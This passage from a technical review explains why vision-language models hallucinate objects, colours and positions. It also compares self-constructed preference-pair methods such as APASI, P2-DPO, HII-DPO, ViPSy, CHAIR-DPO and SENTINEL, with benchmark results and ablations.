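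Later work by Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, looked inside the models and found that they keep objects apart with spatial indices, internal labels that depend on an object's position, not its identity. It traced binding errors to failures of these labels. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes similar "spatial IDs", which the model adds to its internal representation of an object's name. In LLaVA, incorrect IDs led to wrong answers about position, and the researchers attributed the incorrect IDs to a weak encoder or poor integration of image and text. If colours and positions both depend on such labels, one faulty label could cause either kind of error.

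The encoder may also lose information about which features belong to the same object. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) provides a way to measure this separately in an encoder's summary vector and its patch vectors.

### Details that the encoder records but the language model does not use

*P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the visual causes of hallucination into two classes. In a failure of perception, the model lacks the visual evidence or the knowledge to answer, usually because of its encoder or its pretraining. In a failure of perceptual processing, the model has captured the key evidence but still answers wrongly. The distinction matters for self-constructed data because a model that has captured the evidence may be able to produce the correct answer itself.

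Researchers usually check whether a model lacks visual information or fails to use it by training a probe, a small classifier, on the model's internal vectors. If the probe can extract an object's colour, the vectors contain that information even when the model answers wrongly. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) used probes on tasks such as deciding whether two circles overlap. The output of CLIP and SigLIP contained enough information to solve these tasks, and most of it remained after the connector, but the full models often failed.

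Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found the same for tasks such as judging depth and matching points between images. Open models often performed near chance, although a direct readout of their encoders did much better. The researchers tested three explanations:

- **The information degrades on its way through the model.** It remained accessible throughout.
- **The wording of the prompt is at fault.** Tuning the prompt helped only a little.
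- **The language model makes poor use of the information.** Fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the connector.

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) partly contradicts the first explanation. On segmentation tasks, which require outlining objects, visual information increased over the first two thirds of the language model's layers and then dropped steeply. Some kinds of spatial detail may therefore fade late in the model while others remain available.

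#### How many errors are of this kind

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated what share of colour, material and shape errors occur even though the evidence is present. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions such as "What is the color of the car?" about photographs with labelled objects, 6,074 in all.

The attribute probe takes the image vectors from the part of the image that shows an object, such as a car, and passes them through the language model's output layer, which normally ranks possible next words. If the car is yellow, "yellow" should rank above "red" and "blue". The probe calculates this ranking at every layer, and a simple classifier combines the results. A second probe uses the model's attention to check whether the model has located the car. The image vectors come before the question in the input, so the question's wording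 can't affect them.

Both probes found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's. Probes also make mistakes, so the researchers calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object and measured how often the probes then found no evidence. If $u$ is the true share of errors with usable evidence, then

$$u \;\ge\; 1-\frac{\text{share of errors in which the probes find no evidence}}{\text{the same share after adding noise}}.$$

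For LLaVA-1.6, the numerator is 15.6%, and the published bound of 77.5% implies a denominator of about 69%. The bound for Qwen2.5-VL is 61.0%. The calculation assumes that the probes fail to find evidence at least as often when it is truly missing as they do in the noisy images.

To test whether the models could use this evidence, Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from the text to the area of the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the other errors. The difference supports their diagnosis, but about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, so too little attention explains only part of the problem. The category of errors with unused evidence is also broad. A model that gives a traffic light the colour of a nearby car has failed to use the evidence present, but it has also made a binding error by assigning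 the colour to the wrong object.

Zhang and colleagues similarly concluded that LLaVA-1.5-7B can attend to the right part of an image and still answer wrongly. They used TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in images that comes with the location of each answer. For each question, they divided the average attention inside that location by the average attention outside it. When the ratio was above 14, the model was still wrong about a third of the time (its accuracy was 66.29%). TextVQA tests reading, however, so this figure doesn't apply directly to colours or positions.

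They also found that noise too faint for people to notice could make the model hallucinate. Zhang and colleagues build their preference pairs around these two weaknesses. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) found unused evidence in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families, and improved the models' accuracy without training by highlighting the relevant parts of the image.

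#### Why shapes and positions are difficult

Models may get shapes wrong partly because they lack words for them. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that models do much better with named things than with unnamed ones, even when probes show that the internal vectors contain enough information about both. Teaching the models arbitrary names for new shapes closed much of the gap. A model may therefore handle "oval" and "triangular" well but struggle with an irregular outline that the encoder has recorded in detail.

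To work out positions, the language model relies on information about each image patch's place in the sequence, which it receives along with the patch's content. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) argues that image vectors are so large that they drown out this information when the model computes attention. Scaling the vectors down improved spatial answers without harming object recognition. *Attention in Space* (2026) reports that few attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, specialise in spatial tasks. Strengthening these heads improved accuracy, and disabling them reduced it.

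### Habits learned from text

Other errors come from the language model's tendencies and have little to do with the picture. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three such tendencies in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their method, APASI, imitates them to create rejected descriptions.

**Objects that usually occur together.** When describing pictures of couches, the model often mentions chairs, books and dining tables that aren't there. Lu and colleagues found that 67.9% of its invented objects were among the five objects that most often appear with a correctly named one, and 25.9% were the most frequent. They also found that 98% co-occur with correctly named objects, but that figure means little by itself, since almost any two household objects appear together somewhere in a large set of descriptions. The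 evidence would be stronger with the same figures for correctly named objects, because real chairs also tend to stand near real couches.

**Reliance on the language prior.** To measure how much the image affects each word, Lu and colleagues compared the model's next-token probabilities with the image, $p$, and without it, $q$. They used the Hellinger distance,

$$H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2},$$

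which is 0 if the image makes no difference and 1 if the two distributions have no token in common. Suppose the only candidates after "a knife and a" are "plate" and "fork". If the image raises the probability of "plate" from 10% to 50%, the distance is about 0.32. Over descriptions of 1,000 COCO images, the average distance was higher after APASI training, and the trained model also hallucinated less. This is consistent with the language prior causing hallucinations, but it doesn't prove it, since training changed other things too.

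Many of the objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B invents appear late in its descriptions. The descriptions averaged 5.5 sentences, and 51.0% of them contained an invented object. Removing the first sentence lowered this rate only to 49.8%, whereas removing the fourth lowered it to 39.4% and removing the fifth to 37.0%. So in 14% of all descriptions, the benchmark detected invented objects only in the fifth sentence. The model may rely more on its own text as the answer grows. Or it may describe the main objects first and end with small or unclear ones, which would cause more errors anyway. Lu and colleagues did not separate these explanations.

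#### Familiar things with one detail changed

Edited images of familiar things make the language prior conflict with the picture. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on pictures such as a five-legged puma and an Adidas logo with four stripes. All five models answered every question about the unedited versions correctly. On the edited ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the unedited version instead. Accuracy on questions about animals' legs was 2.12%. Telling the models to rely only on the image hardly improved their accuracy.

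The vision encoder is probably not the main cause, because a probe of the encoders could count the legs with 95.26% accuracy. Such a probe requires access to a model's internal vectors, so this result must come from open models, not the five commercial ones.

The bias also comes partly from the image. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21.09 points, to 38.14%, so the surroundings help trigger the familiar answer. Vo and colleagues also made new grids in which one cell broke the pattern. The models had no learned fact about these grids to rely on, but over half of the wrong answers still followed the pattern of the surrounding cells.

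Newer models had the same problem. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 counted correctly in 93.2% of the original images but in 15.1% of the edited ones, where 84.5% of its answers followed the prior. Qwen3-VL-8B was correct in 14.8% of the edited images. GPT-5 did better when asked whether an object was present, with 57.7% of its answers correct and 36.5% following the prior. Both models are older than the leading ones of late 2026. The images were designed to mislead, so error rates on ordinary photographs are probably much lower. Most of the questions are about counting, so the results are only indirect evidence about colours and positions.

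When a model's answer matches its language prior, the answer alone doesn't show whether the prior caused it. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found that many models kept their answer to a visual illusion after an edit had made it wrong. It lists several possible reasons besides the language prior, including low resolution and tangled visual representations. For example, a model that can't detect a fifth leg in an image will probably answer "four".

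### Why generated images mix up colours and positions

Generators make binding errors too. If the prompt asks for a red book and a blue cup, the book may come out blue. Janus-Pro-7B's GenEval score for colour drops from 0.90 with a single object to 0.66 when each of two objects should have its own colour. Part of the drop comes from images that lack one of the objects.

Campbell and colleagues tested four image generators, including DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion Ultra, and had people check the pictures. The generators usually drew the right number of objects up to about five, but accuracy dropped sharply from six. They also made more errors when the prompt contained more feature triplets. Models that describe images show the same pattern, which suggests that both kinds of model have difficulty with binding.

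A generator can lose the link between an adjective and its noun when it encodes the prompt. Many diffusion models encode prompts with CLIP's text encoder. Earlier studies that Li, Koh and Du summarise found that this encoder often misses changes in word order or details about space and number. "A red book and a blue cup" and "a blue book and a red cup" contain the same words, so their vectors may be too similar for the generator to tell them apart. Janus-Pro doesn't have this particular problem because its language model processes the prompt.

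The model can also lose the link between an object and its colour while generating the image. Each part of the image has to take its colour from the right word in the prompt. If the part that will become the red book also takes colour from the word "blue", the book may come out blue or purple.

An object's position depends on the whole picture, but Janus-Pro draws row by row and can't go back. If the prompt puts a computer mouse to the right of a book, the model must leave enough room on the right when it starts to draw the book, possibly several rows before the mouse begins. This explanation is an inference from the model's design, not an experimental result. Oh and colleagues make the related point that rewarding tokens one by one in training can't effectively enforce shape or layout, because the coherence of an image matters far more than any single token. When a mouse is in the wrong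 place, each token may still be reasonable given its neighbours.

Errors in the encoder that Janus-Pro uses to understand images can make the model misjudge the pictures it draws, which matters if it labels its own training pairs. These errors don't directly affect how it draws the pictures.

### What preference training can fix

Preference training can't supply visual information that never reaches the language model. LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder stayed frozen during Lu and colleagues' preference training too, as did those of their other two models. If a frozen encoder produces identical vectors for two images, $I_1$ and $I_2$, then for any request $x$ and output $y$,

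$$\pi_\theta(y\mid I_1,x)=\pi_\theta(y\mid I_2,x)\quad\text{for every setting of the weights }\theta.$$

If a frozen image encoder produces the same vectors for an image of a red car and an image of a blue car, no preference pairs can teach the model to call one car red and the other blue. In practice, two different images rarely produce exactly the same vectors, and the language model may learn to use a small difference that it previously ignored. The limit is absolute only for details that are completely missing from the encoder's output. Training the encoder as well could in principle remove this limit, but a few thousand preference pairs are probably too few to teach it many new distinctions.

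The starting model's probabilities also limit what training can correct. The exact solution behind DPO multiplies these by $e^{r/\beta}$, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 and a reward difference of 1, the odds of the better output against the worse one grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the correct colour is red and the model was originally 1,000 times more likely to write "green", it ends up about 22 times more likely to write "red". If it was originally a billion times more likely to write "green", it remains about 45,000 times more likely to do so.

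DPO can teach a response that the reference model is very unlikely to produce, although such responses are hard to learn. Zhang and colleagues argue that DPO cannot teach a response the reference model would never produce, because the training signal vanishes as the response's starting probability approaches zero. This overstates the problem, because language models normally give every token some probability, and the log-ratio between the trained and reference models starts at 0 however unlikely the response is.

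Sampling a model several times gives a quick indication of whether it can produce the correct answer. If it gives the correct colour 10% of the time, 20 samples will include that colour about 88% of the time. On questions with only two answers, some samples will be right by chance, so a better test uses pairs of images with opposite answers and checks whether the model's answers change with the image.

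| Cause | How to test for it | Could preference training fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder does not record the detail | Train a probe on the patch vectors; it does no better than chance | No, if the encoder stays frozen |
| The model ties an attribute to the wrong object | Compare scenes in which objects share features with scenes in which they don't; ask about each object in a separate crop | Partly, if some samples have the right combination |
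| The language model does not use a recorded detail | The probe succeeds but the answer is wrong; highlighting the object corrects some answers | Yes, this is the most promising case |
| The signal about position is too weak | Ask about left/right pairs, then scale down the image vectors and repeat | Possibly, but changing the model may work better |
| The language prior overrides the image | Edit familiar images and count the answers that match the usual fact | Yes, if the model can't learn the preference from the text alone |
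| The model adds objects that usually occur together | Use adversarial POPE questions; check whether invented objects are frequent companions of real ones | Yes |
| Errors gather late in long answers | Calculate the hallucination rate for each sentence position | Yes, but the model may simply write less |
| Colours leak between generated objects | Compare prompts with one coloured object and prompts with two | Partly, if some images are correct |
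| Generated objects are in the wrong place | Swap "left" and "right" in the prompt and generate several images for each version | Partly, with training that takes the whole image into account |

Several causes can contribute to the same error, so it helps to start by probing the model. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared probes after the encoder, after the connector and at the language model's output, which shows where a detail becomes unavailable. Probing doesn't need much data, since the attribute probe of Veikherman and colleagues still worked well with a few dozen labelled examples for each colour, material or shape. For edited images, *CounterCount* (2026) sorts answers into correct, biased (the usual count) and other errors. A high share of other errors suggests that the model can't count the objects at all, so preference pairs aimed at the language prior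 are unlikely to help.

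## Making pairs by spoiling the answer or the image

Researchers don't need a verifier to label a preference pair if they make one output worse on purpose. If they take a model's description of a photograph and add an object that isn't there, the altered version should be less accurate than the original. The original can contain errors too, because DPO only needs one output to be better than the other.

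The weak point is that nobody checks whether the spoiling worked. An object added to the answer may be in the photograph, or the model may describe a distorted image correctly.

### Early methods: bad prompts and distorted images

POVID relied on GPT-4V to write most of its errors. Two methods from spring 2024 got the errors from the model being trained.

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced STIC in *Enhancing Large Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension*. They had LLaVA-1.6-7B describe 6,000 unlabelled COCO photographs, using prompts written by GPT-4. The model produced the preferred description from a detailed, step-by-step prompt. It produced the rejected one from either a prompt to imagine likely objects or an ordinary prompt with a distorted photograph.

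One photograph showed a skier in a blue and yellow jacket. When the researchers altered the colours, the model described a purple jacket, which is wrong for the original photograph. When they lowered the resolution instead, the model still described a blue and yellow suit, so it can't learn anything about the colour from that pair.

STIC raised the model's average on seven general benchmarks from 54.7% to 58.7%, partly through a second training stage and a prompt that asks for a description before the answer. None of the seven is a dedicated hallucination test. The rejected descriptions contributed to the gains. When Deng and colleagues trained on the preferred descriptions alone, scores rose less on two benchmarks and fell slightly below the original model's on a third.

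SeVa is even simpler. In *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked LLaVA-1.5 the same question about a photograph and a distorted copy. They labeled the answer to the original as preferred and the other as rejected. They dropped pairs with identical answers, which removed about half of the 16,000 pairs.

The strength of the distortion mattered. On MM-Vet, a general benchmark, the 7B model scored 30.5 before training, 33.7 after training with randomly flipped images, 37.2 with moderate noise and 34.6 with strong noise. Hallucination fell only slightly, from 36.7% to 34.9% of sentences containing an error. This may be partly because most of the questions were about text in images, such as the title on a book cover.

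### APASI: adding an object to the description

Lu and colleagues argue that bad prompts and distorted images don't reproduce the mistakes that models really make. APASI instead imitates the three tendencies they found in LLaVA-1.5-7B: inventing frequent companions of real objects, relying on the language prior and making errors late in a description. The procedure has six steps:

1. **Describe the images.** The model describes about 23,000 images from its own instruction data. These descriptions are the preferred outputs.
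2. **Build a co-occurrence graph.** A script extracts the objects from all the descriptions, using the dictionary WordNet and a list of synonyms. It links any two objects that appear in the same description and counts how often they do. The graph therefore records the model's own associations.
3. **Choose the sentences to replace.** The injection rate of 0.2 means that the script replaces a fifth of the sentences, rounded to a whole number. It never replaces the first. In a description of $L$ sentences, sentence $k$ has the weight $w_k = 1+(k-1)/L$, which favours later ones. With five sentences, the chances for the second to the fifth are 20%, 23%, 27% and 30%.
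4. **Choose an object.** The script looks up an object that often accompanies those in the remaining sentences but that the description doesn't mention.
5. **Write a sentence "blind".** The script puts this object into one of 21 standard openings, such as "In the foreground, there is a". The model completes the sentence from the request and the preceding text, without the image, so it has only its language prior to go on.
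6. **Swap the sentences.** The description with the new sentence is the rejected output.

Lu and colleagues show a photograph of a black cat on a green couch. A pair for this photograph could look like this:

- **Preferred:** A black cat is walking across a green couch. The couch stands in front of a window. Daylight fills the room. Several pillows lie on the couch. The room looks comfortable.
- **Rejected:** A black cat is walking across a green couch. The couch stands in front of a window. Daylight fills the room. *In the background, a dining table can be seen, with a few books on it.* The room looks comfortable.

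The script only had to supply "dining table". The blind model can add the books itself because it associates them with tables and living rooms.

This procedure can produce wrong labels in two ways. First, APASI checks that the description doesn't mention a dining table, but doesn't check whether the photograph shows one. If the model had overlooked a real table, the pair would train it to keep doing so. Second, the sentence that APASI removes may already contain an invented object. LLaVA-1.5-7B's real description of the cat photograph had five sentences, and three of them mentioned a chair, a dining table or books that weren't there. With the weights above, APASI would replace one of those three 73% of the time, swapping one invented object for another. Most descriptions are better than this one, and using reference answers as the preferred outputs hardly changed the results, so the second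 problem probably does little harm overall.

#### Results

Before training on these pairs, 51.0% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions contained an invented object, and 13.7% of the objects it mentioned were invented. Training on 6,000 pairs only reduced the first rate to 46.0%. With 23,000 pairs, the two rates fell to 38.1% and 9.2%, and with 130,000 pairs they fell to 23.2% and 5.1%. Since the pairs need no labelling, producing more of them mainly takes computing time.

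APASI also worked on Qwen2-VL-7B, a newer model with a different design. The model made its own pairs, and its share of hallucinated descriptions fell from 44.4% to 23.8%.

Lu and colleagues report no coverage scores, so the trained models may hallucinate less partly because they mention fewer objects. This is a particular risk with APASI because every injected sentence adds an object.

#### Which details matter

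Lu and colleagues changed one part of the injection at a time and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B again:

| Version | Descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 51.0% |
| Full method | 38.1% |
| Later sentences no more likely to be replaced | 39.7% |
| Random absent objects, not frequent companions | 44.4% |
| Single words replaced, not whole sentences | 49.6% |
| No guiding object | 66.7% |

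A photograph of a man holding a kite shows how the last two versions failed. Replacing single words produced a man "holding a car" with long streamers. The model being trained was already unlikely to write that, so it learned little from rejecting the sentence. Without a guiding object, the blind model wrote that the kite was flying high in the sky, which Lu and colleagues count as correct. The pair therefore contained no injected error, and training penalised a true sentence.

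This version made the model considerably worse than no training at all, although pairs without errors might be expected to have no effect. This may be because a blind model with no object to introduce mostly elaborates on what the text has already mentioned, while the original sentences more often bring in something new. Training would then have taught the model to mention more objects, including invented ones. Lu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

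The share of hallucinated descriptions also depended on the injection rate. It was 38.1% at rates of 0.2 and 0.3 but 46.4% at 0.6, probably because heavily altered descriptions are too easy to tell apart from the originals. At 0.1 it was 49.2%. Rounding at that rate leaves about half of the descriptions with no sentence to replace, but the lost data can't fully explain the higher share, since 6,000 pairs at a rate of 0.2 gave a better result.

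Enlarging the synonym list, an apparently minor component, had a larger effect than the sentence weights. It changed the full method's result from 38.1% to 31.7%. Such lists are an external resource, although they are free and contain no information about the images.

### P2-DPO: changing what the model sees

APASI writes errors directly into the text, whereas P2-DPO changes the image so that the model produces the errors itself. Zhang and colleagues designed P2-DPO for cases in which a model attends to the right part of an image but still answers wrongly. They took images and questions from the RLHF-V dataset, without its human labels, and built two kinds of pairs.

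**Focus pairs** compare an answer based on a closer look with one based on a partly erased image.

1. The model receives the question with an instruction to locate the relevant region first. This makes its attention more concentrated.
2. An algorithm slides windows of several sizes over the attention map. It selects the one where attention stands out most from the surroundings, relative to the window's size, and crops the image there.
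3. The model answers with both the full image and the crop in view. This is the preferred answer.
4. The algorithm partly erases the same region in the original image, and the model answers again. This is the rejected answer.

If the question is about the colour of a car, the crop shows the car in more detail. When the car is partly erased, the model may answer with a common car colour. Focus pairs can therefore contain wrong attributes as well as absent objects, but nothing guarantees that the two answers differ in the intended way.

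**Noise pairs** compare answers to a clear and a noisy image. The rejected answer comes from an image with random noise. The preferred answer comes from the original image and uses contrastive decoding, a method that favours words that the clear image makes more likely. At each step, the model computes a score $s$ for each plausible next token, once with each image, and combines the two:

$$s_{\text{new}}=(1+\lambda)\,s_{\text{clear}}-\lambda\,s_{\text{noisy}},\qquad \lambda=0.1.$$

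Suppose "plate" scores 3.0 with the clear image and 1.0 with the noisy one, while "fork" scores 2.8 and 3.0. The new scores are 3.20 for "plate" and 2.78 for "fork", so the lead grows from 0.20 to 0.42. The odds of "plate" relative to "fork" rise from about 1.2 to 1.5.

In training, the model is given the noisy image and has to favour the answer to the clear image. Light noise should make the model more robust, but if the noise is heavy enough to hide the plate, training would reward the model for naming something that isn't visible.

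#### Two filters and an outside check

Both filters use the model's own probabilities. The first removes pairs in which either answer has a perplexity of 2.5 or more. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to the model, and 2.5 corresponds to a typical token probability of 40%. The second removes the 5% of pairs with the most extreme differences in log-probability between the two answers. Together, the filters reduced 5,733 pairs to 5,446.

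Neither filter checks the answers against the image. To find out how many labels were wrong, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-Max, a large language model, compare the answers with the good and bad human answers in RLHF-V. It flagged 510 pairs (9%) because the preferred answer was clearly wrong or worse than the rejected one. The filters had removed 236 of these, so about 5% of the remaining pairs were faulty by this standard. The true share of useless pairs is probably higher, since Qwen3-Max did not flag pairs whose answers were equally good.

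#### Results

On AMBER, P2-DPO reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions with a hallucination from 36.4% to 26.7%. Ordinary DPO on RLHF-V's human-labelled pairs only reduced it to 34.5%. P2-DPO also uses a modified loss, so this comparison doesn't prove that the self-made pairs are better. Its training still depends on an outside model, CLIP, to set how much weight each kind of pair gets.

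P2-DPO also improved LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 score on AMBER's yes/no questions, from 64.1 to 71.7 for attributes and from 62.4 to 70.9 for contact between objects. With the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of hallucinated descriptions fell from 29.0% to 24.9%, but the attribute score slipped from 83.8 to 83.4 and the contact score barely changed. The evidence that these pairs correct attributes therefore comes mainly from an older model that started with a much lower score.

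Both kinds of pairs contributed. In the ablations on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of hallucinated descriptions was 29.3% with both (the full method), 33.6% with focus pairs alone and 34.7% with noise pairs alone. The full method's share was 26.7% in the main results, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference, so gaps of two or three points between versions are weak evidence.

### Newer variants that use outside tools

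Two methods from 2026 reach lower hallucination rates, but both use an outside model as a verifier.

*HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for images that make a particular model hallucinate. The object detector GroundingDINO finds an object in a photograph, such as the sink in a bathroom, and a script masks it. These steps repeat until the detector no longer finds a sink. The model then describes the masked image ten times, and the image qualifies if at least five descriptions still mention a sink.

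The pairs come from the model's own descriptions of these images. The preferred and rejected versions begin with the same text and differ in one sentence. GroundingDINO checks whether the objects in both sentences appear in the image, and the sentence that mentions an absent object becomes the rejected one. The masking produces difficult examples but does not determine the labels.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of hallucinated descriptions on AMBER fell from 35.5% to 13.5%. Masking random objects, instead of those the model kept mentioning, lowered it to 15.8%. Masking each object only once, which sometimes left part of it visible, lowered it to 15.6%. Random masking achieved about 90% of the full reduction, so most of the benefit seems to come from the detector-checked pairs and not from choosing images that fool this particular model.

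Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, object that injected errors can differ from what the model would normally write. Their method, ViPSy, takes both answers in a pair from the model's own descriptions instead of spoiling one. The model being trained first writes several captions for a photograph, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large makes a new picture from each. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares the new pictures with the original and lists the objects that recur. The model being trained then writes eight descriptions with this list as a hint, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B picks the best and the worst.

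The share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER descriptions that contained a hallucination fell from 36.8% to 9.6%. The average of five hallucination scores fell from 25.2 to 3.7 with the hints and to 7.1 without them, so most of the improvement came from letting a strong judge choose between the model's own descriptions. The average was higher, between 11.2 and 16.0, when other models wrote the descriptions, which supports Nam and Jeong's view that the text should come from the model being trained.

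AMBER is the best basis for comparing these methods, since the protocols for Object HalBench vary.

| Method | What it spoils | Outside tools | Invented objects on AMBER, LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIC | Prompt or image | GPT-4, to write prompts | Not reported |
| SeVa | Image | None | Not reported |
| APASI | Answer | Synonym lists | 7.8% → 6.0%; 3.5% with 130,000 pairs |
| P2-DPO | Image | CLIP, to weight the losses | 7.8% → 5.9% |
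| HII-DPO | Image | GroundingDINO | 8.4% → 2.7% |
| ViPSy | Nothing | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7.9% → 1.8% |

### What to spoil, how much and how plausibly

Spoiling the answer gives precise control over the error. The two outputs can be identical except for one sentence, so most of the training signal concerns the injected object. But the wording may reveal which output is the rejected one. APASI's injected sentences always start with one of 21 openings, so a model could learn to avoid those openings without using the image.

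Spoiling the image can lead the model to make mistakes in its own words, about colours, shapes and positions as well as objects. But the two answers may differ in many ways at once, or both may be correct, so spoiling the image depends more on filtering than spoiling the answer does.

Moderate spoiling usually works best. APASI did best with about one sentence in five replaced, and SeVa with enough noise to cause errors but not enough to make the answers obviously wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger noise kept widening the reward margin between preferred and rejected answers during training, even after the benchmark score had started to fall, so a wide margin doesn't show that the pairs are good.

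Models learn more from plausible errors than from absurd ones, as APASI's results with frequently co-occurring objects, random objects and single words show. But a plausible object, such as a dining table in a living room, is also more likely than an absurd one, such as a giraffe, to actually be in the photograph.

A few inexpensive checks can expose bad choices:

| Problem | How it shows |
|---|---|
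| The injected "errors" are often true | A person finds them when comparing 100 pairs with their images; after training, the model may hallucinate more than before |
| The errors are absurd | The model gives the rejected outputs very low probabilities even before training; the loss falls quickly, but the hallucination rate hardly changes |
| The distortion is too weak | Many pairs have identical or equally correct answers |
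| The distortion is too strong | The reward margin keeps growing while benchmark scores fall |
| The wording reveals the label | A language model can pick out the rejected outputs without seeing the images |
| The model learns to name fewer objects | Coverage and length fall along with the hallucination rate |

These checks are worth running on one or two thousand pairs before producing a full set. Comparing 100 pairs with their images is especially useful because no other check in the table tests the labels directly.

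### Injecting wrong colours and positions

APASI and HII-DPO target mentions of objects that aren't in the image, although LLaVA-1.5-7B had more trouble with colours and shapes. It seems possible to extend the method to wrong attributes and positions, but the labels become less reliable.

For colours, a script could find phrases such as "a green couch" and change the colour. APASI's poor result with single words doesn't rule this out, because "a brown couch" makes sense, unlike "holding a car". The new colour could be one that the blind model predicts for a couch, which would imitate the language prior, or that of another object in the scene, such as the black of the cat, which would imitate a binding error.

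The label is correct only if the original colour is right. Suppose the model names the correct colour 80% of the time and the script picks a replacement at random from nine others. Then 80% of the pairs are labelled correctly, about 18% compare two wrong colours, and about 2% have reversed labels because the script accidentally corrected the description. If the script picks only likely colours, it will make more of these accidental corrections.

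Positions are harder to spoil because "left" has only one opposite. If the model's original answer is wrong, swapping "left" and "right" corrects it, so the preference label is reversed. A model that is right 75% of the time would produce 25% reversed labels, and a model that guesses would produce useless ones.

Mirroring the photograph works better. The model describes the original and its mirror image, and the script keeps the pair only if "left" and "right" swap. It then uses the description of the mirror image as the rejected output for the original. If the model reliably gets the answer right in half of all cases and guesses independently in the rest, it is again right 75% of the time. The script discards half of the guessed cases because the answer stays the same, which lowers the share of reversed labels from 25% to about 17%. SeVa's flipped images resemble this, but Zhu and colleagues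 used them as a general distortion, mostly with questions about text, so their results don't show whether mirroring would correct errors about position.

The same idea could work for colours if an image editor recoloured only the couch. STIC alters the whole photograph, which changes every colour and can't teach the model which colour belongs to which object. Recolouring a single object requires another outside tool to find its outline. Mirroring requires no outside tool, but it only helps with left and right. For "on" and "under", the photograph would have to be turned upside down, and the model might make mistakes just because such pictures are unusual.

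## Making pairs by checking and correcting the model's own answers

LLaVA-1.5-7B mentions an absent object in about half of its detailed descriptions, so researchers can sample its ordinary answers, find the mistakes and pair each faulty answer with a cleaner one, instead of inventing errors. The rejected answers then contain errors that the model really makes. The difficulty is then in labeling the answers, which requires a verifier.

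### CHAIR-DPO: counting invented objects

Compagnoni and colleagues built a simple version, CHAIR-DPO, which uses the CHAIR score to choose the preferred answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered each request in its instruction data twice, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. A script calculated the share of invented objects in each answer and marked the one with the lower share as preferred. Compagnoni and colleagues had no human annotations for this data, so they used the object detector DETR to list the objects in each image.

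Nearly 90% of the pairs had equal scores. Dropping these left about 70,000 pairs, and training on them reduced the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination from 35.0% to 14.7%. Keeping the ties and labelling them at random reduced the share only to 17.2%.

Like CHAIR, the rule doesn't account for wrong colours, wrong positions or omissions. It therefore ranks a short answer that names one real object above a detailed one that names nine real objects and one invented one.

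### SENTINEL: stopping at the first invented object

Two complete descriptions can differ in many ways besides their errors, so Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, compared single sentences. They had found that one invented object tends to lead to more. When they kept invented objects out of the second sentence of a description, LLaVA-1.5 also invented fewer objects in later sentences, which supports the idea that it makes late errors partly because it builds on its own text.

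The researchers first used this finding without any training. The model wrote five candidates for each sentence, and a detector removed those with invented objects. The share of Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucination fell from 52.7% to 33.5%, but writing so many candidates made the model much slower. Their training method, SENTINEL, does the sampling and checking once, to build the pairs:

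1. **Sample the next sentence.** The model writes several candidates for the next sentence of a description and stops each one at the full stop.
2. **Extract the objects.** A parser turns each candidate into short statements such as "cat, sit on, chair", and a script keeps the concrete nouns.
3. **Check each object.** Two detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO World, look for the object in the image. It counts as real if both find it and as invented if neither does. If they disagree, the script ignores it.
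4. **Form a pair.** A sentence with only real objects becomes the preferred output, and one with an invented object becomes the rejected output. The preferred sentence must also mention something that the description has already named.
5. **Continue from the clean sentence.** The script adds the preferred sentence to the description and returns to the first step.

Suppose the description so far is "A black cat is walking across a green couch." One candidate continues with "The couch stands in front of a window", and another with "A chair stands beside the couch". Both detectors find the couch and the window, and neither finds a chair, so the window sentence becomes the preferred half of a pair and the chair sentence the rejected half. The window sentence is then added to the description before the next round. The text before each pair therefore never contains an invented object, and the rejected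 sentence contains the first one.

#### The sentence-level loss

Peng and colleagues call their loss context-aware DPO, or C-DPO. It is the DPO loss with the description so far, $c$, treated as part of the input, so it compares only the two sentences that follow. The log-ratio of a sentence $s$ is then

$$\rho(s)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s\mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid x,c)}.$$

Despite its name, this method gives the same loss as ordinary DPO on the two longer texts, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. The log-probability of a whole text is the log-probability of $c$ plus that of the sentence after it. Since both texts begin with the same $c$, its contribution cancels when DPO subtracts one log-ratio from the other. Leaving $c$ out only saves computation and avoids rounding errors.

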